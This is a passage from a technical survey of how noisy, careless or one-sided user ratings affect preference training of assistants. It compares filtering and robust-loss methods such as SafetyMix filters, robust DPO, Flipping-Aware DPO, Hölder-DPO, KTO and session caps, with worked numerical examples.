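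But people can also be fast because they have lowered their threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the same weak preference, a person takes only a quarter of a second and picks the better-liked option 52% of the time. A developer who gives more weight to fast choices would give more weight to these nearly random ones, but one who discards fast choices would lose the clearest preferences. Consistency can help distinguish the two cases, because fast choices that follow a stable taste are probably sincere. It doesn't help detect one-sided clicking, which is also perfectly consistent.

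The model also leaves out the time it takes to read the answers. At 240 words a minute, an 80-word answer takes 20 seconds to read, so 15 of them take five minutes. The user at the station rated 15 in two minutes and can't have read them all in that time. But a user might read several answers, then scroll back and rate them all at once, so the developer should measure the time from when an answer appears on the screen, not from the previous click. A user may also need only one line to see that an answer is in the wrong language, so a short reading time is a reason to look more closely at a rating, but not enough to dismiss it.

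### SafetyMix, a test with simulated users

The researchers at Meta who built BlenderBot 3 expected some users to give useless or hostile feedback. To test ways of filtering it, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) created the SafetyMix benchmark in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. Its simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe, which is simpler than judging whether an answer is good. The messages came from an existing collection with reliable labels, so the researchers knew which of the simulated users' labels were wrong.

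Each training set had only 200 messages, and each user supplied about ten of them. Half of the users were "helpers", who labelled everything correctly. The other half were all of one problematic type:

- Lazy users gave random labels 80% of the time, which corresponds to an attentiveness of 0.2.
- One-sided users marked everything as safe, or everything as unsafe.
- Adversarial users gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In one version they used ordinary messages, and in another, messages written to be hard to classify, such as insults without swear words.
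- "Gaslight" users supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and marked them all as safe.

The filters compare users' labels with a model's predictions:

1. Split the training messages into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and let it predict the labels.
2. In example removal, delete every message where the prediction and the user's label disagree.
3. In user removal, calculate the share of disagreements for each user and delete everything from users above a threshold.
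4. In combined removal, delete the worst users, then delete the remaining disagreements.
5. Train the final model on what is left.

The table shows how often the final model misclassified new messages, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally. For perfect removal, the researchers used their knowledge of which users and labels were bad.

| Users mixed with helpers | No filter | Example removal | User removal | Combined removal | Perfect removal |
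|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Lazy | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Always "safe" | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Always "unsafe" | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Adversarial, ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Adversarial, hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 5% |
| Gaslight | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

For lazy users, removing only examples worked as well as removing both examples and users, so knowing who gave each label didn't help further. It did help for one-sided users, where removing only examples or only users hardly helped but removing both halved the error.

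One-sided labels also did a lot of damage relative to the number of errors they contained. Only 10% of the messages in the original collection were unsafe, so if the training sets had a similar mix, users who always said "safe" were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 40% for lazy users. The always-safe users still caused the higher error rate, because all their mistakes were on the rare unsafe messages.

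Every filter failed on the gaslight users. Nobody in these training sets labelled the hard unsafe messages correctly, so a model trained on the other parts tended to predict the same wrong labels that the users gave. Ju and colleagues also tried a method that keeps every message but mixes the model's own predictions into the labels during training. In the gaslight case, its error was 21%, the same as with no filter.

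The researchers also tested a softer filter, which scores each label by combining the probability the model gives that label with the average probability it gives the user's other labels. Suppose both count equally and the filter deletes labels that score below 0.5. It would then keep a doubtful label with a probability of 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9 (a score of 0.75), but delete it if they average 0.3 (a score of 0.45). The filter reduced the error to 9% with lazy users, but only to 17% and 21% with the one-sided users. It did no damage when there were only helpers, while the removal methods raised the error from 4% to 5% or 6%.

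SafetyMix is now mainly of historical interest because its classifier had only 128 million parameters and each training set was tiny. Half of the users were unreliable, presumably far more than in most products. The more basic limitation is that its labels have right answers, which preferences often lack.

### Tests on BlenderBot 3's users

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 527 messages that people had written to the chatbot, and the filters had to find the rude or pointless ones. The filters used scores from an existing safety classifier, and they worked better when they took the user's other messages into account than when they judged each message alone. But someone can write politely and still rate carelessly, so this test doesn't show how well the filters detect careless ratings.

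Shuster and colleagues had announced that they would use such filters on the feedback from BlenderBot 3. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, did so with 94,428 thumbs ratings from the public website. They removed all ratings from users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on messages where three crowdworkers had agreed:

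| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% |
| Users' thumbs after removing suspicious users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' judgments | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' judgments and filtered thumbs | 89.2% |

Filtering the users' ratings gained 1.3 percentage points, while replacing them with only 22,928 crowdworker judgments gained 8.1. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because they also supplied the answers for the test. Still, if careless or hostile users were the main problem with the ratings, a good filter should have closed more of the gap. Either the filter missed many of these users, or most of the difference has other causes, such as users and crowdworkers wanting different things.

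The users' thumbs agreed only loosely with the crowdworkers' judgments. The crowdworkers considered 90% of the liked messages good, but also 82.5% of the unrated ones. Across the reasons users gave for a thumbs-down, they considered about 49% of the disliked messages good. If random clicks caused all of this disagreement over disliked messages, they would make up roughly 60% of the thumbs-down ratings, but the true share is probably much lower.

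The researchers also could not have found the bad ratings by looking for offensive conversations alone. Even in conversations with many offensive messages, the crowdworkers considered liked messages good more often than unrated ones (81% against 77%). Xu and colleagues conclude that many users who were hostile to the chatbot still rated it sincerely.

User removal also needs several ratings from each person. A user with only one rating disagrees with the model either 0% or 100% of the time, so the filter would remove everyone in this group who disagreed.

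### Estimating attentiveness with two unequal models

In Cai and Li's design, two language models of unequal strength answer each prompt. This works as a gentler attention check, because careful users should prefer the better model most of the time, while careless ones should choose it about half the time. The developer only needs to record how often each user picks the better model, without looking at the questions or answers.

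To turn these counts into estimates of attentiveness, Cai and Li use expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some of its variables are hidden. In its simplest version, there are only attentive and casual users:

1. Start with a guess for the share of attentive users and for the attentiveness of each group.
2. For each user, calculate the probability of belonging to the attentive group, given their choices and the current guesses.
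3. Set the share of attentive users to the average of these probabilities. Then estimate each group's attentiveness again, counting each user towards both groups in proportion to the probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the better model has a win rate of 0.74, 80% of users are attentive with an attentiveness of 0.98, and the rest have 0.2. By the attentiveness equation, an attentive user picks the better model with probability $0.5 + 0.98 \times 0.24 = 0.735$ and a casual one with probability $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.24 = 0.548$. For a user who picks it 28 times out of 50, the probability of being attentive is

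$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.735^{28} \times 0.265^{22}}{0.8 \times 0.735^{28} \times 0.265^{22} + 0.2 \times 0.548^{28} \times 0.452^{22}} \approx 0.10$$

A user who picks it 37 times has a probability of more than 0.99. If these were the only two users, step 3 would change the attentive group's attentiveness from 0.98 to 0.93 and the casual group's from 0.2 to 0.25, and step 2 would run again with these values.

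A few ratings are weak evidence of whether a user is attentive. In this example, the probability that a user is attentive is 80% before they rate anything. It falls to 77% if they pick the better model 3 times out of 5, and rises only to about 94.6% if they pick it all 5 times. One of Cai and Li's rules accepts a user as attentive only if the probability reaches 95%, so nobody with five ratings could pass. With 50 ratings, a 50% cutoff would exclude about 2% of attentive users and accept nearly 20% of casual ones.

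A larger gap between the models gives faster results. If the better model has a win rate of 0.98, a user who picks it 3 times out of 5 has only a 0.08 probability of being attentive. But the user then has to read an answer from a much weaker model in every comparison.

To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each. A reward model stood in for careful judgment, and each user followed it with a probability equal to their attentiveness and otherwise tossed a coin. The researchers then kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained Qwen2.5-7B on their choices with DPO. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those from before training:

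| Source of the prompts | Simulated users | All users | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Attentive or casual | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Wide range of attentiveness | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentive or casual | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Wide range of attentiveness | 67% | 68% |

The filter helped in all four cases, although it discarded a fifth of the users. In another comparison, Cai and Li varied how often one model's answers beat the other's. Filtering raised the result from 58% to 64% at a win rate of 0.98 and from 60% to 64% at 0.74. When both answers came from the same model, the result stayed at 59%, because careful and careless users then pick each side equally often. Knowing every user's true attentiveness would have given 67% in each case.

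The best number of users to remove depends on how many are careless. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were fairly attentive, but keeping fewer worked better when more of them were casual. A developer doesn't know in advance how many users are careless, but the EM estimates give some indication. In simulations with two groups, the largest relative error in the estimates was 12% with 200 users and 50 choices each, and 0.5% with 800 users and 200 choices each.

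These results show that the method works when users behave as it assumes. The simulated users clicked at random when they weren't paying attention, and their attentiveness never changed. A real user who always picks the longer answer would look very attentive if the better model writes longer answers. Someone who always presses the left button would be easier to catch, as long as the product shuffles the order of the answers.

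### Why a burst can pass both filters

User removal and EM both score each user on all of their ratings, so they can miss a single careless session by a usually careful user. Suppose a user gives 200 ratings, 15 of them in a careless burst. If a model's predictions differ from 25% of the careful ratings and 70% of the careless ones, the burst raises the user's overall disagreement rate from 25% to 28%. A threshold low enough to flag this user would also remove many careful users.

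The same happens with Cai and Li's method. A user who makes 35 careful choices and 15 random ones will pick the better model about 33 times out of 50. With the numbers from the earlier example, the method gives this user an 88% probability of being attentive. A developer who keeps everyone above 50% will keep the careless session, and one who requires 95% will discard the 35 careful choices along with it.

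Example removal can in principle delete only part of a user's ratings, but in the short-answers case it would make the assistant's estimate worse. After the burst, 21 of the 35 ratings are thumbs-down, so a model trained only on this user's ratings and the length of the answers would predict a thumbs-down for every short answer. The filter would delete the 14 careful thumbs-up and keep the whole burst, and the estimate would fall from 0.41 to $1/23 \approx 0.04$. With a model trained on everyone's ratings, the filter would be less likely to make this mistake, but it would tend to delete the user's ratings wherever their taste differs from the majority's.

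### Checking each session

The developer can look for a burst by comparing each session with the same user's other sessions. The run of 15 thumbs-down at the station, with its odds of 1 in 70 million, would stand out. Shorter runs are much weaker evidence. If a user normally gives 30% thumbs-down, the chance of five in a row is $0.3^5$, or about 1 in 400, so about 2,400 of every million careful sessions would start that way.

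These calculations treat ratings as independent, but the answers in one session are often related. If the user asks only about a subject the assistant handles badly, and dislikes 80% of the answers, the probability of 15 thumbs-down in a row is about 3.5%. Those ratings would be accurate, and discarding them would hide the assistant's weakness on that subject from the developer.

A fault in the service can have the same effect. If the assistant starts cutting off its answers mid-sentence, careful users will give it one thumbs-down after another. The developer can check for this in other users' ratings from the same few minutes. Suppose those users gave 200 ratings and normally give 30% thumbs-down. The developer would expect about 60 thumbs-down, and the number would rarely fall below 47 or rise above 73 by chance. If there are 120, the service probably had a fault. If there are 62, a general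 fault is unlikely, but a fault may affect only some people, so the developer should also check users with the same app version and similar questions.

This comparison can't rule out a change in the user's taste. Judging by the run alone, boredom and a new taste may be about equally likely, but reading times can help distinguish them. Suppose 60% of careless sessions are as fast as this one, but only 2% of attentive sessions are. If pace is unrelated to the run within each kind of session, boredom is then about 30 times as likely as a new taste, or about 97% likely. The developer would have to measure these two percentages in the product, for instance by asking some volunteers to rate carefully and others to rate as if they were bored, as Goldammer and colleagues did with their questionnaires.

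Random clicking is harder to spot than one-sided clicking. If the user had tossed a coin for each of the 15 ratings, about seven would have been thumbs-up. A careful user who approves 70% of answers gives seven or fewer thumbs-up out of 15 about 5% of the time, so the session would hardly stand out. Cai and Li's method would also be inconclusive, because with a win rate of 0.74, picking the better model 8 times out of 15 leaves the probability that the user is attentive at about 0.50. Such a session also does less damage than one-sided clicking, and the assistant would have gone on writing short answers.

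## Tests of methods that discount doubtful ratings

A developer who suspects that a session's ratings are careless can discount them, giving them less influence without deleting them from the log. Researchers have mostly built discounting into the loss, the penalty that training minimises, and tested it on artificially flipped choices. If an assistant learns online, the developer can also limit how much one session changes its behaviour.

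### Correcting for a known error rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every logged choice has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, and that the developer knows this rate. Their corrected loss combines the usual DPO penalty for the logged choice, with weight $a$, and the penalty for the opposite choice, with weight $b$. On average over the flips, the true choice should count once and its opposite not at all:

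$$(1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b = 1, \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,b + \varepsilon\, a = 0$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$a = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad b = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Suppose the model scores answer A one point above answer B, so that the usual penalty is 0.31 if the log shows A as the user's choice and 1.31 if it shows B. The corrected penalties are −0.02 for A and 1.65 for B. If the user truly prefers A, the log shows A 80% of the time, and the average corrected penalty is $0.8 \times (-0.02) + 0.2 \times 1.65 \approx 0.31$, the same as the usual penalty with clean data.

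Robust DPO gives every choice, including the wrong ones, more influence over the scores than ordinary DPO does, so it doesn't discount any single rating. The errors cancel only on average, which means the method needs more data. Chowdhury and colleagues show that at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many choices as ordinary DPO needs with clean data, or 2.8 times as many when the flip rate is 0.2.

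A share $c$ of random clicks amounts to a flip rate of $c/2$, so with 30% random clicks the right setting is 0.15. Robust DPO then recovers an 80% preference from a log that shows 71%. If the developer guesses the rate wrongly, a model that can fit each preference freely learns the following instead:

| Assumed flip rate | Learned preference |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 71% |
| 0.05 | 73% |
| 0.15 (correct) | 80% |
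| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.29 | 100% |

A guess that is too low is fairly harmless, since it only leaves part of the error uncorrected. Too high a guess exaggerates the preference, and above 0.29 the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it. An older method, conservative DPO, avoids this by giving both penalties positive weights, but it weakens preferences further. At a setting of 0.15, it would turn the logged 71% into 65%.

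The correction fails when careless clicks all go in one direction, even if the developer knows exactly how many ratings are wrong. In the short-answers case, about 30% of the 35 ratings are wrong, and the logged approval is 40%. The correction gives $(0.40 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.25$, which is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected figure. This happens because the formula moves approval rates away from 50%, and the burst of thumbs-down had already pulled this one below 50%. A developer who knew that 15 of the 35 ratings were reflex thumbs-down could calculate $0.40/(1 - 15/35) = 0.70$, but this requires knowing the direction of the errors as well as their number. *SquareχPO* (2025) similarly notes that random flips at a known rate are easier to handle in theory than Huber's contamination, which allows errors of any kind.

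Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method, robust DPO, on film reviews. They used 10,000 choices between pairs of answers to train GPT-2 large, an early language model, to continue reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier determined the better answer in each pair. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference, then flipped 40% of the choices. After 1,000 training steps, the classifier gave robust DPO's reviews an average score of 0.99, the same as with clean data, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. The test conditions were close to ideal, since the errors were random and the researchers had set the error rate themselves.

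Nobody knew the true rate of wrong choices in Anthropic's dialogue data, so the researchers tried settings from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy with 0.1. The best setting isn't a good estimate of the true rate, because accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while the correction mainly changes the size of the difference. The researchers then measured how much each method improved the model's win rate against the answers people had chosen. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement was 51% for robust DPO, 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

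A better win rate doesn't prove that a method has corrected errors in the ratings. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), the researchers deliberately flipped about 27% of the labels and corrected for it with robust DPO. This worked better than ordinary DPO, and they suggest that the added noise may prevent overfitting. Part of robust DPO's advantage on real data could therefore come from reduced overfitting rather than from handling careless choices.

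Im and Li recommend a robust method only if the model's internal representations separate right and wrong cases poorly. They leave a comparison between robust and ordinary losses to future work.

### Letting the error rate depend on the example

People are more likely to make mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, therefore estimate a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. If $p$ is the model's probability that a careful rater would make the logged choice, then the probability of seeing that choice is

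$$(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

With one rate for all pairs, this would be the correction that Christiano and colleagues used, whose 10% random answers amount to a flip rate of 0.05. In Flipping-Aware DPO, a small logistic regression calculates $\varepsilon_x$ from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and the scores the model gives them. Training works as follows:

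1. Train the language model for a while on all the choices. At this stage, models tend to learn general patterns before they fit individual errors.
2. Keep the language model fixed and adjust the logistic regression so that the logged choices become as probable as possible.
3. Keep the logistic regression fixed and train the language model with the estimated flip probabilities.
4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3.

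A pair with a flip probability of 0.5 has no influence on the language model, and above 0.5 its influence reverses. The method could discount a burst of careless clicks if the developer added features such as how long the answer had been on the screen. If fast clicks carried no information, the method would assign them a flip probability near 0.5, and the 15 clicks at the station would barely count. Xu, Ye and colleagues didn't use timing, and their datasets don't come from product logs.

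The tests used simulated errors that depended on the pair. The table shows results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. Accuracy is measured on clean test pairs, and the win rate compares the model's answers with those it gave before preference training.

| | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-Aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, accuracy, no added flips | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, accuracy, 40% flipped | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
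| UltraFeedback, win rate, 40% flipped | 64.4% | 57.8% | 69.8% |
| HH Golden, accuracy, 40% flipped | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| HH Golden, win rate, 40% flipped | 26.9% | 54.1% | 78.6% |

Robust DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was below 50%, worse than chance, because it assumes that every choice is equally likely to be flipped, which was badly wrong here. Flipping-Aware DPO lost almost no accuracy. Its advantage also held for larger models. With 40% of the UltraFeedback choices flipped, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 65.0% to 78.9%.

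These results seem to overstate how well the method would handle ordinary careless clicking. The researchers flipped a choice whenever another logistic model gave it a flip probability above 0.8, and in their plots this probability closely tracks answer length. The errors therefore followed the kind of pattern the method was designed to detect, whereas a bored user's random taps would be unrelated to answer length. The flip rate also doesn't fully explain the results, since accuracy on UltraFeedback was lower with 10% of choices flipped (67.2%) than with 40%.

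The method also depends on its first step. In one test on HH Golden with 20% of choices flipped, skipping that step lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 77.0%. If the language model has already learned the wrong rule, the logistic regression will treat the correct choices as the suspicious ones.

### Ignoring choices that look absurd

Another approach gives less weight to choices that the model rates as improbable. In ordinary DPO, the choices that most contradict what the model has learned influence it most. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that several robust versions keep this weakness. A wrong choice's influence on the model never falls to zero, however absurd the choice looks. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies this influence by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is again the probability of the logged choice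 and $\gamma$ is a positive number the developer sets.

The table compares how strongly one choice affects the score difference under each method. Methods that need a flip rate use 0.2, and $\gamma = 1$. In the first two columns of numbers, the model gives a probability of 73% to the answer it scores higher. In the last column, that probability is 98%.

| Method | Choice agrees (73%) | Choice contradicts (73%) | Choice contradicts (98%) |
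|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Robust DPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Flipping-Aware DPO | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Fujisawa and colleagues report that Hölder-DPO finds wrong labels accurately in controlled datasets and can estimate their share without clean data. They also found that removing suspicious choices from Anthropic's dialogue data improved several training methods. Their estimate assumes that a well-trained model gives wrong choices almost no probability. This is reasonable if one answer is plainly bad, but not if careful people disagree about which answer is better.

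*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows that a single choice can reveal little about whether it was flipped. Suppose half of all choices are flipped and the developer knows the true preferences exactly. If people truly prefer one option in a pair 80% of the time, even the best possible test will be wrong about whether a choice was flipped in 20% of cases. Finding every flipped choice among 10,000 would require preferences of roughly 99.99% on every pair.

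Fewer flips make the problem harder in another way. If 10% of choices are flipped, then 26% of the choices on an 80% pair go to the less popular answer:

$$0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

Only 0.08 of this comes from flips, so about 69% of the surprising choices are sincere. Reversing every surprising choice would make the data worse.

Luo and colleagues give each choice a weight from 1 (trusted) through 0.5 (ignored) to 0 (reversed), and penalise every departure from 1, so a choice loses influence only if the model strongly contradicts it. In their tests with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped, the win rate didn't fall as errors increased, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on clean labels. This is encouraging, but undoing the flips would only restore the clean labels, so the method must also have helped in some other way, or the clean labels already contained errors.

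This method would probably miss the short-answers burst. After the burst, the equal-count assistant estimates the chance of approval at 0.41, so neither a thumbs-up nor a thumbs-down is very unlikely under that estimate. All 35 ratings would therefore keep their full weight.

### Learning from single thumbs with KTO

DPO and its variants need pairs of answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), learns from single thumbs. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO first calculates $r$, which measures how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since training began. It then compares $r$ with a reference point $z$, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. Leaving out adjustable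 weights for the two kinds of thumb, the loss is

$$\text{thumbs-up: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big), \qquad \text{thumbs-down: } 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. A thumbs-up makes the answer more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

The curve $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so ratings that strongly contradict the model have little effect. Each rating's pull on the model is proportional to $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which gives the same numbers as the Hölder-DPO row above. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected this to protect against noise, because an approved answer that the model scores very low may have the wrong label. They also warned that KTO could ignore ratings that are correct but hard to learn.

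This protection depends on which kind of thumb is in the majority. Suppose all short answers have the same score, and the two kinds of thumb have equal weight. The average loss is then lowest when $\sigma$ is as close as possible to 1 if most thumbs are up, or to 0 if most are down. With 14 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, KTO favours short answers as strongly as it can, and adding up to seven careless thumbs-down doesn't change this. After the ninth, most thumbs are down, and KTO disfavours short answers just as strongly. An assistant that estimates the approval rate switches preference at the same point, but its estimate changes gradually.

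Neither Chowdhury and colleagues nor Xu, Ye and colleagues included KTO in their comparisons. The argument that KTO tolerates careless ratings therefore rests mainly on the shape of its loss function, and it applies poorly to a burst of such ratings.

### Slowing down an online system

An assistant that learns online can take smaller steps. With a step size of 0.1, the burst lowered the estimate from 0.70 to 0.14. With a step size of 0.02, the burst would lower it only to $0.7 \times 0.98^{15} \approx 0.52$, and the assistant would keep writing short answers. But the assistant would respond more slowly to a real change. If the user's true approval of short answers fell from 70% to 30%, the estimate would on average take 35 ratings to drop below 0.5 instead of 7. At the assumed rate of one rating for every 25 short answers, that is about 875 short answers instead of 175.

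A cap on the number of ratings per session targets bursts more directly. Suppose the assistant counts at most three. If the 20 careful ratings came from ten sessions with two ratings each, all of them still count, but only three of the 15 careless ones do. The equal-count estimate is then

$$\frac{14+1}{14+9+2} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60$$

instead of 0.41. If the user really does start to dislike short answers, nine thumbs-down are enough to bring the estimate below 0.5. Without the cap, the user could give them in one session. With it, they need three.

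The developer also has to decide which three ratings count. Taking the first three is simple, but they may not be typical of the session. If a user gives ten thumbs-up and five thumbs-down in one evening, counting each as a fifth of a rating is better, which adds two thumbs-up and one thumbs-down. Either way, a careful user who rates 15 answers loses most of their influence. The cap also fails if a user rates carelessly out of boredom on three separate train journeys.

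A developer could instead wait to adopt a new rule until a separate session supports it. That session has to be judged on its own ratings, because the equal-count assistant's estimate would still be below 0.5 when the session began. Suppose the assistant starts writing long answers only if most of the next five ratings on short answers are thumbs-down. It would then switch about 16% of the time if the user still approves 70% of short answers, and 84% of the time if approval has fallen to 30%.

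Delay also helps this user because the assistant keeps writing short answers while it waits. It therefore continues to collect the ratings that could expose the mistake and avoids the trap Denrell describes. The CharacterFlywheel team at Meta went further and used predicted user reactions only to rank candidate training examples.

The assistant could also ask the user when it is unsure. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, tested a similar approach with contextual bandits, systems that repeatedly pick one of several options for a given situation and see the result only for the option they picked. The system asks an expert when the entropy of its choice probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. The simulated experts recommended the right option with a fixed probability and otherwise a random one. Seraj and colleagues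 report large improvements with few questions, even when the experts were often wrong.

Seraj and colleagues' rule would question the user at the station while they are tapping without reading, because that is when the assistant is most uncertain. An assistant that counts every rating equally is confident before and after the burst of careless clicks, and its uncertainty peaks after the eighth. The experts in Seraj and colleagues' work make independent errors, so the timing of a question doesn't affect the quality of their answers, but it does affect a bored user's. A better rule would be to wait for a session that contradicts earlier ones, then ask in a later session. The assistant could then show a short and a long answer side by side, as suggested earlier for checking written notes.

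### What the theory of corrupted feedback guarantees

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, study a learner that picks among options while an adversary alters some of the results. They measure the total alteration by $C$, which is at most 15 for the burst. Regret is how much worse the learner does than if it had always picked the best option. Their algorithm doesn't need to know $C$, and its extra regret grows in proportion to $C$. They also prove that no algorithm that performs optimally on clean data can avoid this kind of growth.

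The guarantee covers one-sided clicking, because the adversary can alter results in any way. The idea is easiest to see if the learner knows $C$. Fifteen altered ratings can shift an average over $n$ ratings by at most $15/n$, so the learner adds this amount to its margin of error and keeps an option until the evidence against it exceeds the wider margin. Suppose the user approves 70% of short answers and 60% of long ones. The possible shift in the average for short answers falls to the size of this difference after 150 ratings, which would take 3,750 short answers if the user rates 4% of them. A learner this cautious would have to try both styles for a very long time to learn one user's taste.

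Di, He and Gu (2024) prove a similar result for choices between two options in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*. Their algorithm gives less weight to choices in situations it knows little about, where a false answer could mislead it most. The extra regret again grows in proportion to the number of corrupted choices.

These guarantees assume that the learner gets feedback after every attempt and that the underlying preference never changes. Neither assumption holds for most product users. If someone's taste changes, the theory treats all their new ratings as corruption.

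### Who pays for discounting

Any method that discounts surprising ratings also discounts sincere ratings from people with unusual tastes. Suppose 10% of users like answers written in verse, and 5% of all ratings are reflex thumbs-up. Of every 1,000 ratings on such answers, 95 are sincere thumbs-up and 50 are careless ones. A filter that deletes all 145 because the model predicted a thumbs-down removes almost two sincere ratings for every careless one. On answers that 90% of users like, the same filter would keep all 50 careless thumbs-up along with 855 sincere ones, because the model would predict a thumbs-up.

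Recommender systems often learn from clicks and purchases, some of which are accidental. A common remedy is to give less weight to actions that the model predicts poorly. Zeng, Lu and Zhang (2026), in *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias*, point out that a purchase can be hard to predict simply because the model was trained on few purchases of that item. They prove that if sincere and accidental actions are generally harder to predict for rare items than for popular ones, this remedy shifts influence towards the popular items.

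In one common version, the weight is the predicted probability raised to a power, such as 0.2. A purchase with a predicted probability of 0.8 then gets a weight of 0.96, and one with 0.1 gets 0.63. Zeng and colleagues' correction, Popularity-Aware Denoising, lowers the weights less for less popular items. With their main settings, if the item in the second purchase is only 1% as popular as the most popular item, the purchase's weight rises from 0.63 to 0.96.

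They tested three recommendation models on film ratings, book purchases from Amazon and restaurant reviews from Yelp. Recall, shown below, is the average share of a user's held-out items that appeared among the model's top 50 recommendations:

| Model and dataset | No denoising | Lower weights | Deletion | Popularity-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMF, Amazon | 12.2% | 12.3% | 12.9% | 13.7% |
| GMF, Yelp | 8.6% | 8.7% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
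| NeuMF, Amazon | 11.0% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 12.8% |
| NeuMF, Yelp | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| LightGCN, Amazon | 17.7% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| LightGCN, Yelp | 12.2% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 11.4% |

For the two simpler models, denoising usually helped a little, and the popularity-aware version helped more. LightGCN, the most accurate of the three on these datasets, worked best without denoising, and ordinary denoising lowered its recall by about a fifth or more. LightGCN combines information from related users and items, which may already smooth out some of the errors.

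Zeng and colleagues also measured how many different items the systems recommended and how evenly they spread recommendations across items. Ordinary denoising often reduced both, and the popularity-aware version usually recovered part of the loss. The size of the effect varied between datasets and models. The researchers didn't repeat the experiments with different random starts, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

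The definition of noise in these experiments also differs from carelessness. On Amazon and Yelp, an action counted as noise if the user gave fewer than three stars. For films, any rating below five stars counted, including four-star ratings, which are unlikely to be accidental. The experiments therefore show how denoising affects the prediction of highly rated items, but careless clicks might be distributed differently.

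Developers want to know whether a particular user has a particular taste, and the taste's popularity is a crude substitute for that. A user who approves answers in verse on five different days probably likes them, even if few others do. Comparing a rating with the same user's earlier sessions is less likely to discount such a preference wrongly than comparing it with the majority's ratings, but new users have no earlier sessions.

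| Method | Assumption | Information needed | Evidence | Failure case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | Random errors at one common rate | The error rate | Film reviews with 40% flips; Anthropic dialogues | One-sided clicking; a rate set too high |
| Flipping-Aware DPO | Errors follow features of the example | Useful features and a mostly correct starting model | Simulated flips of up to 40% | Random tapping; tastes that follow the same features |
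| Hölder-DPO, reliability weights | Wrong choices strongly contradict the model | Mostly reliable choices | Proofs and tests with added flips | Weak preferences; a burst that changes the majority |
| KTO | Most thumbs on similar answers are right | Single thumbs | Mainly the shape of the loss | A careless majority |
| Smaller steps | Bursts are short | None | Calculation for the short-answers case | Slow response to real change |
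| Session cap | Ratings in one session share a cause | User identifiers and times | Calculation for the short-answers case | Repeated bursts; long careful sessions |
| Delayed adoption | The next session is careful | Ratings from a later session | Calculation for the short-answers case | Users who rarely rate |
| Asking the user | The user answers attentively | A well-timed question | Simulated experts with independent errors | Asking during the burst |
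| Corruption-robust bandits | Limited total error and a fixed taste | Feedback on every attempt | Proofs | Rare ratings; changing tastes |
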